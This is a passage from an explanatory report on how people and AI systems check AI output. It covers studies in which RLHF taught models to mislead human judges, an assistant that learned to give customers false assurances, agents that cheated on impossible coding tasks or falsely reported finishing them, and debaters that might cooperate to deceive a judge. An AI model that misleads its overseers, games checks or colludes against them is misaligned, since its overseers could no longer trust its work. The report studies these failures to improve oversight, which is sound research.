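
The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a participant wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that participants looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one example, the error in the earlier model's program was easier to spot, even though that program passed 58% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 27%.

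The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Participants had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the argument in front of them. People with more time might have caught more errors, although Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who had 20 minutes and access to the web, still grew more confident in wrong answers.

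Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of the imperfect rewards. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found two problems that the original paper does not mention. The reward models scored arguments about a passage without access to the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text. During training, the language model received only a short piece of the passage, less than a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened examples lacked the information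 needed to answer the question. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and could improve almost only by becoming more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model, which they prompted to reason before answering. They gave both this model and the reward model the full text. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They saw no sign of *reward hacking*, which they define as the reward going up while accuracy goes down.

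Chandna and colleagues' follow-up test leaves the cause uncertain. When they restored both problems but kept the newer model and the new prompt, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the prompt must account for part of the difference. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the original claim. It excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at 50%, but Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. Chandna and colleagues also retrained with only one of the two reward models for the reading task, and they did not have people judge the results.

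*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real reviewers cannot check a long document in limited time, and that many developers shorten texts during training. The first point is reasonable, since overseers often have to judge an argument whose sources they cannot check. The second is weaker, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try not to ask a model about text it had not seen. The reading results are best taken as evidence of what happens when a model can seldom answer correctly and its judge cannot tell whether it has.

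The programming result holds up better. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on ordinary users' feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people. Their doubts are about training on ratings from people hired to judge outputs.

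Another experiment avoids the problem of missing information. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small open model, Llama-3-8b, as a shopping assistant before and after training for users' immediate satisfaction. When the assistant's information showed that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed 11.8% of the time before this training, and 67.9% after, that the product had the feature. When the information did not mention the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

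The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training weakened the link between these estimates and the model's claims to customers much more than it damaged the estimates themselves. A language model classified the claims, and this part of the study did not test whether they fooled anyone. Still, the results show that a model with the relevant facts can learn to misstate them if it is rewarded before the customer can discover the truth.

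### When AI agents do the safety research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this concern to a plan for making very capable AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents would do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. The paper reports no new experiments.

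It begins with tasks that have no clear test of success and that people systematically misjudge. Researchers cannot safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Experts may disagree about that judgment or share the same mistake.

If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The closest evidence for this is probably the wrong programs that passed the participants' own tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI-generated research is optimised more strongly for approval.

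Agents may also make errors that reviewers do not expect because people seldom make them. An agent might save a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Anyone who notices the name can fix it, but subtler clues would be harder to catch, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from details that a human reviewer would not think to check.

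Another premise is that the agents' errors will be correlated, because the agents share training data, methods and often the same underlying model. Suppose a reader initially thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they provide no evidence if it is. Then the chance that the system is unsafe is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher.

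More research does not help if it rests on the same assumption. It also leaves reviewers less time for each paper, which may make them more inclined to accept what a machine has produced.

Bowkis and colleagues add that future safety arguments may use concepts that people cannot understand. Software can check a formal proof that nobody understands, but it cannot establish that the proof's assumptions describe how a real system will behave. This is the most speculative premise, because it depends on what kind of argument safety turns out to require.

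Finally, safety researchers may not be able to correct mistakes the way scientists usually do, through later work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until later experiments and theory forced them to abandon the idea. In safety research, the event that reveals the mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must do these hard-to-judge tasks reliably the first time. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or break hard judgments into easier ones, but they find serious unsolved problems with both approaches.

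The premises about correlation and feedback seem the strongest, because they would matter even if nobody trained the agents on approval. The feedback claim goes too far if it means that researchers will get no feedback at all. When Anthropic found that its models had entered real companies' systems, it learned about a failure that was serious but not catastrophic. Such incidents can correct some overconfident assessments, but they would not help with a system that behaves well until it can do much greater harm.

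Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that current errors are also easier to catch than the ones the argument predicts. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Researchers could count these cases because they knew the tasks had no honest solution.

### Rewarding work that people can check

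The best reply is that developers can change what they reward. If a model can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, being right may be the easiest way to win approval. The rise from 49% to 72% in Chandna and colleagues' repeat of the reading task fits this, although they changed several things at once. A developer could give the judge the source documents and more time, and require the model to cite the passages it relied on.

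Developers can also reward clarity directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model to judge solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They trained a larger model both to write correct solutions that the small model would accept and to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As training progressed, people working under time limits judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the deceptive ones less accurately.

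In that experiment, training a model to convince a weaker judge made honest solutions easier for people to check, but the same procedure also made deliberate errors harder for them to catch. The researchers could reward honest solutions because they knew the right answers. They also found that training only for correct answers can make solutions harder to follow, so a developer who wants checkable work may have to train for it separately.

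A reward for passing checks is only as good as the checks. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programs were easy to test, but the reward used only two simple tests, and participants tended to write simple tests too. The participants had no part in training the model, but its programs still misled them because their tests resembled those used for the reward. A developer who keeps one check out of training to measure progress should therefore choose one that works differently from the training checks, such as a much larger set of tests or an expert with no time limit.

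Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on substitutes for research without known answers. Laypeople could use a proposed method to judge work that experts can already assess, or agents could attempt finished research projects whose results were not in their training data. They also propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could then count the errors the second team missed, at least for the kinds of errors that the first team and its agent thought to hide.

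## Using machines to extend expert checking

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ACL and EMNLP, two language-technology conferences, grew from about 3,400 to more than 8,000 over the same years. AI helps authors write papers faster, but reading one carefully still takes a person about as long.

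Reviewer overload may also make itself worse. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical model by Liu and Tan called the "review death spiral". Overworked reviewers judge less accurately, so acceptance becomes more random. More authors then submit weak papers hoping to get lucky, which adds to the load. In the model, only reviewers who are better at telling good papers from weak ones can stop the spiral.

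### What another reviewer adds

In the *BMJ* training trial, reviewers reported an average of 29% of the major errors in the first paper. If three such reviewers worked independently and each had a 29% chance of reporting any given error, the chance that at least one would report it is

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ = 64%.

Five reviewers would find 82% of the errors, and nine would find 95%.

Real reviewers will do worse than this because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose no reviewer can notice half of the errors, and each reviewer has a 58% chance of noticing each of the others. Each reviewer still finds 29% of all the errors on average, but three together find only 46%, and no number of reviewers can find more than 50%.

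Language models miss many of the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields and had six models review them using the same software. The best model caught 71.6% of the errors and the weakest 33.0%. Together, the six caught 83.3%. If they had missed errors independently, they would have caught about 99%, and we would expect just two independent reviewers as good as the best model to catch 92%.

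Using several different models may catch more errors than running one model repeatedly. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran each general-purpose model three times. The repeat runs found no additional errors, although Litvak did not vary the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The best single system caught 71 errors, while the general-purpose models from three companies together caught 91. Adding two commercial reviewing tools raised the total to 93.

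Using more reviewers also increases false alarms. If three independent checkers each object to 5% of sound passages, at least one will object to 14% of them. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut this to under 1%, but checkers who each find 29% of the errors would then catch only 20%. A majority vote worked well for the five readers of machine-written prose because each of them was usually right. When each reviewer misses most errors, it is better to collect every objection and have someone check them.

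### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, software can do that last step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company took down three within 24 hours. The cause was a sign error. OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts in that time, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026). These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in a day.

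About 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics. For the others, readers have to rely on the written argument. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the results without formal proofs might contain errors.

The most widely used proof checker in this work is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author, whether a person or a model, writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's notation. A small core program then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and what the author has already proved. If one step fails, the program rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how well it reads, so fluency doesn't help a false proof pass.

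Lean checks only that a formal proof establishes the statement it was given. It would normally reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of the steps, but it might accept one with a wrong sign in the theorem itself. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant.

Such mismatches can be easy to miss. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who wanted to show that one quantity is never smaller than another might write that their difference is never negative. If both quantities are natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof of this even when the first is smaller. Similarly, if a mistake in a definition means that no object satisfies it, any theorem about all such objects is trivially true.

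The reader also has to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, which is quick because Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. Finally, the reader has to compare the formal theorem with the paper's text, since the theorem may not cover everything claimed in the text.

This still saves a lot of reading, because a formal proof can run to thousands of lines while its statement may fit on a page. It saves the most when the statement uses definitions from Lean's standard library, which many mathematicians have already examined and used. If the theorem depends on new concepts, someone has to read all their definitions too.

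Proof checkers can verify software in the same way, with the same limit. In the experiment on supervising a coding agent, one program was supposed to add up charges and subtract refunds. Proving that the program met its specification would have helped little if the specification had also left out the refunds.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

Most research papers contain claims that nobody can state in Lean. For these, an AI reviewer can at best point to a possible error for someone to check. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They had AI models insert 357 errors into the papers, ranging from subtle to blatant. The errors were of four types: citations that misreport the cited work, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as typing errors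 or an abstract that contradicts the paper.

The table compares the two systems that caught the most. One is GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that read the paper once, with long instructions. The other is Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines models from three companies, runs code to check numbers and math, and downloads the cited papers.

| Type of planted error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
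| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

Reading the cited papers made a large difference in astrophysics but none in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature. Catching a misreported citation means checking whether a real work supports the claim attached to it, which reference-checking tools leave to people. Skepthical still missed about half of these errors, mostly because it never selected the claim for checking.

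A system that has the tools to check something may not use them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also download papers from arXiv, but it never did so in the astrophysics test. When the researchers gave it a one-sentence request for a referee report, it only read the paper and replied, and it caught 29% of the astrophysics errors. When they gave it detailed instructions, it wrote and ran its own calculations and caught 61%.

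How the software divides up the reading also matters. OpenAIReview, the program that Nguyen and colleagues tested, reads a paper one passage at a time, comparing each passage with its neighbours and with a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. This raised the share of reasoning errors caught from 36.8%, when a model read the whole paper at once, to 68.4%.

These scores can't be compared directly with the 29% for human reviewers, because no people took these tests and the errors were different. Zubeldia and colleagues chose errors that have a definite location in the text, which suits software. AI models decided which errors each system had caught. One of the researchers checked 132 of those decisions, all for one paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the models had given too much credit.

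*ProReviewer* (2026) reported much lower scores on another test, which used 115 papers in which researchers had altered one finding, result or conclusion. The best AI reviewer, a new system built on a small model, reported the error in 27% of the papers, while older systems built on a much larger model scored 15% to 21%. The scoring counted an error only if the final review listed it as a weakness, and the new system sometimes identified an error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

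Omissions were the hardest errors to detect in Litvak's test, and accounted for all seven that no system caught. Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (recording a study's plan in advance) from one paper, along with the assurance that it reported every measure. Without them, a reader should wonder whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported the ones that worked, but none of the systems flagged the omission. An editor who requests a trial's patient data is also asking for something missing from the manuscript.

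AI reviewers might also help conferences decide which papers need the most human attention. Nguyen and colleagues paired strong conference papers with weak ones, judging strength by citations, awards and reviewers' scores. OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of the pairs. But the papers date from 2021 and 2022, so the model may have learned from its training data which ones had become well known.

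### False alarms and invented criticism

Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the systems the original papers, without planted errors, and had judges (mostly AI models) assess each objection. For most systems, the judges considered fewer than 10% of the objections clearly false. This figure doesn't measure how often the systems objected to sound passages. Objections about mathematics were much less reliable than average. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

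There was a partial trade-off between detecting errors and avoiding false alarms. Compared with a one-sentence request, a short prompt listing the kinds of error to look for raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics from 61% to 69%, but it also raised the share of false objections from 9% to 17%.

The Nguyen team made OpenAIReview available to the public and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews. Users approved of its comments 1.44 times as often as they disapproved, and their most common complaints were about false positives and nitpicks. These votes are only a rough measure of accuracy, because an author may dislike a correct criticism.

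Even correct comments take time to read. In Litvak's test, the best system cost 30 cents a paper, made 512 comments on ten papers and caught 71 of the planted errors. Litvak did not assess the other comments, which could be false alarms or could point out flaws that were already in the papers. At the same rate, the system would make about 1.1 million comments for a conference the size of NeurIPS. Reading them at two minutes each would take roughly 37,000 hours, or about 20 working years.

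The criticism can be fabricated too. A review might say that a paper lacks a comparison that appears in one of its tables, and an editor who trusts the review could reject a sound paper. Lin and colleagues count a statement in a review as hallucinated if the paper contradicts or does not support it, whether a person or a model wrote the review. To test detectors, they had a model insert such statements into human-written reviews while keeping the original style.

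General-purpose models were poor at telling the altered reviews from the originals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the altered reviews but, judging by its published scores, also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. After the researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, on examples from their collection, it caught 85% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged only about 4% of the unaltered ones.

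The trained model raised more false alarms when tested on errors that nobody had planted. Annotators found 20 hallucinated claims in 1,161 real conference reviews. A version of the model trained on another conference's reviews caught all 20, but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the reviews that had none. If the 20 claims were in 20 different reviews, the model flagged about 272 reviews, and only about 7% of those contained a hallucinated claim. With only 20 cases, its true hit rate could be as low as 86%.

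Such a detector could still reduce the work, since an editor would examine 272 reviews instead of 1,161. Some of its false alarms occurred because a reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer.

### How experts and models compare

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people as well as models in *FindTheFlaws*. They assembled long answers in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and the invented language Lojban, and had experts mark the errors. They then asked other experts, or in some cases one of the original annotators, to judge whether an answer or a sentence was flawed and to say what was wrong. The table is calculated from their scores.

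| Material | Who judged | Flawed items caught | Sound items rejected | Error correctly described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to medical exam questions | One clinician | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| Legal arguments | One lawyer | 82% | 4% | 59% |
| Surgical arguments | Majority of three clinicians | 90% | 9% | 85% |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar | One expert | 87% | 1% | 87% |

The clinicians accepted more than half of the wrong answers to the exam questions, even though they could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The researchers deliberately made this test hard by choosing mostly questions GPT-4 got wrong. Many of the clinicians had also trained in Britain, while the questions came from an American exam. Several clinicians working together would probably have done better.

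Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 answered only 20% of these questions correctly. The one clinician who judged the whole set then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%. The others, who had divided the questions, still agreed about 54% of the time. Telling experts how often a model is right evidently does not make all of them more sceptical.

The researchers tested five models from 2024 and early 2025, all since superseded. Nearly all beat the single clinician on the exam questions, but all fell well short of the expert in Lojban. Some models were better at recognising that an answer was flawed than at explaining why. On science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed answers about as well as the best models but was clearly worse at explaining the flaws.

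That gap matters for oversight because a judge who rejects a wrong answer for the wrong reason may be relying on a cue that usually accompanies errors, such as clumsy wording, and will miss errors that lack it. Judges can also miss errors in the reasoning behind a right answer. When an explanation reached the correct verdict on a program through faulty reasoning, human programmers identified the fault only 26% of the time.

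### Judging research proposals

Researchers also have to judge which projects are worth doing, a question with less clear-cut answers than whether a planted error is present. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgment by having Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asking experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

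Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Among preferences they felt strongly about after discussion, agreement rose to 68%. The team then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, for which the estimated agreement was 77%.

To get the 77%, the team randomly chose one score for each proposal from researchers who had not helped set the answer, then checked whether the preferred proposal still scored higher. This probably understates how well one person would do, because one score could come from a strict marker and the other from a lenient one. When the same researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but the team could check only 50 pairs this way.

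The best model in August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even this result is hard to distinguish from luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the research would succeed, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The team also kept only the pairs on which researchers felt sure, which favoured people over models. Baig and colleagues found some evidence for a simpler explanation of the low scores. When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. On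 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

### When the system is stronger than its judge

As AI systems improve, the gap between a system and the person or model judging it may widen. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight depends on that gap. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. In their version, a judge plays against the system it oversees:

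chance that the judge succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − judge's rating) / 400)).

When the judge and the system have equal ratings, the judge succeeds half the time. The judge's success rate falls to 24% if the system is rated 200 points higher, and to 9% if it is rated 400 points higher.

These ratings measure skill at one task, which can differ from general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that the two are related by a line with three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot do the task at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with general ability until it reaches a ceiling, as players of noughts and crosses do once they know how never to lose.

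The slope of the middle part matters most. Suppose a judge and a system with the same general ability are evenly matched at a task, and the system then gains 400 points of general ability. If each general point adds 0.5 points to the judge's task rating and 0.1 to the system's, the judge still succeeds 44% of the time. If both then gain 400 general points, the judge's chance rises to 67%. With the slopes reversed, the judge's chance starts at 24% and falls to 11%. Oversight can therefore get easier or harder as models improve, depending on whether general ability adds more to the judge's task rating or the system's.

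Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to four kinds of contest between language models. One was *debate*, a proposed method of scalable oversight in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, often a weaker model, decides which is right. The method relies on the idea that a false claim should be harder to defend than to refute. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, but more capable debaters did not win more often. This pattern is favourable for oversight, but on another set of questions, greater capability did not help either judges or debaters much.

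They then considered a chain of judges, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Adding links narrows the gap between each judge and the model it checks, but every check has to succeed. Three independent checks that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 73% of the time. Even with the best number of links, Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a general gap of 400 points, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. Their estimates for the other three contests were between 9% and 14%, but a random judge would almost never win those.

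The estimates depend on strong assumptions. They extend straight lines fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, with no ceiling, and treat the links in the chain as independent. Their measure of general ability comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two chatbots' answers they prefer. A model can gain votes by writing more appealing answers, so the scale may partly measure fluency. The estimates are therefore more useful for showing what oversight depends on than for predicting how often it will work.

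Debate may also reward the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model asked to name the most likely next word in a document. The model may identify the right word from many small patterns it cannot explain, while another word is easier to defend. Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.
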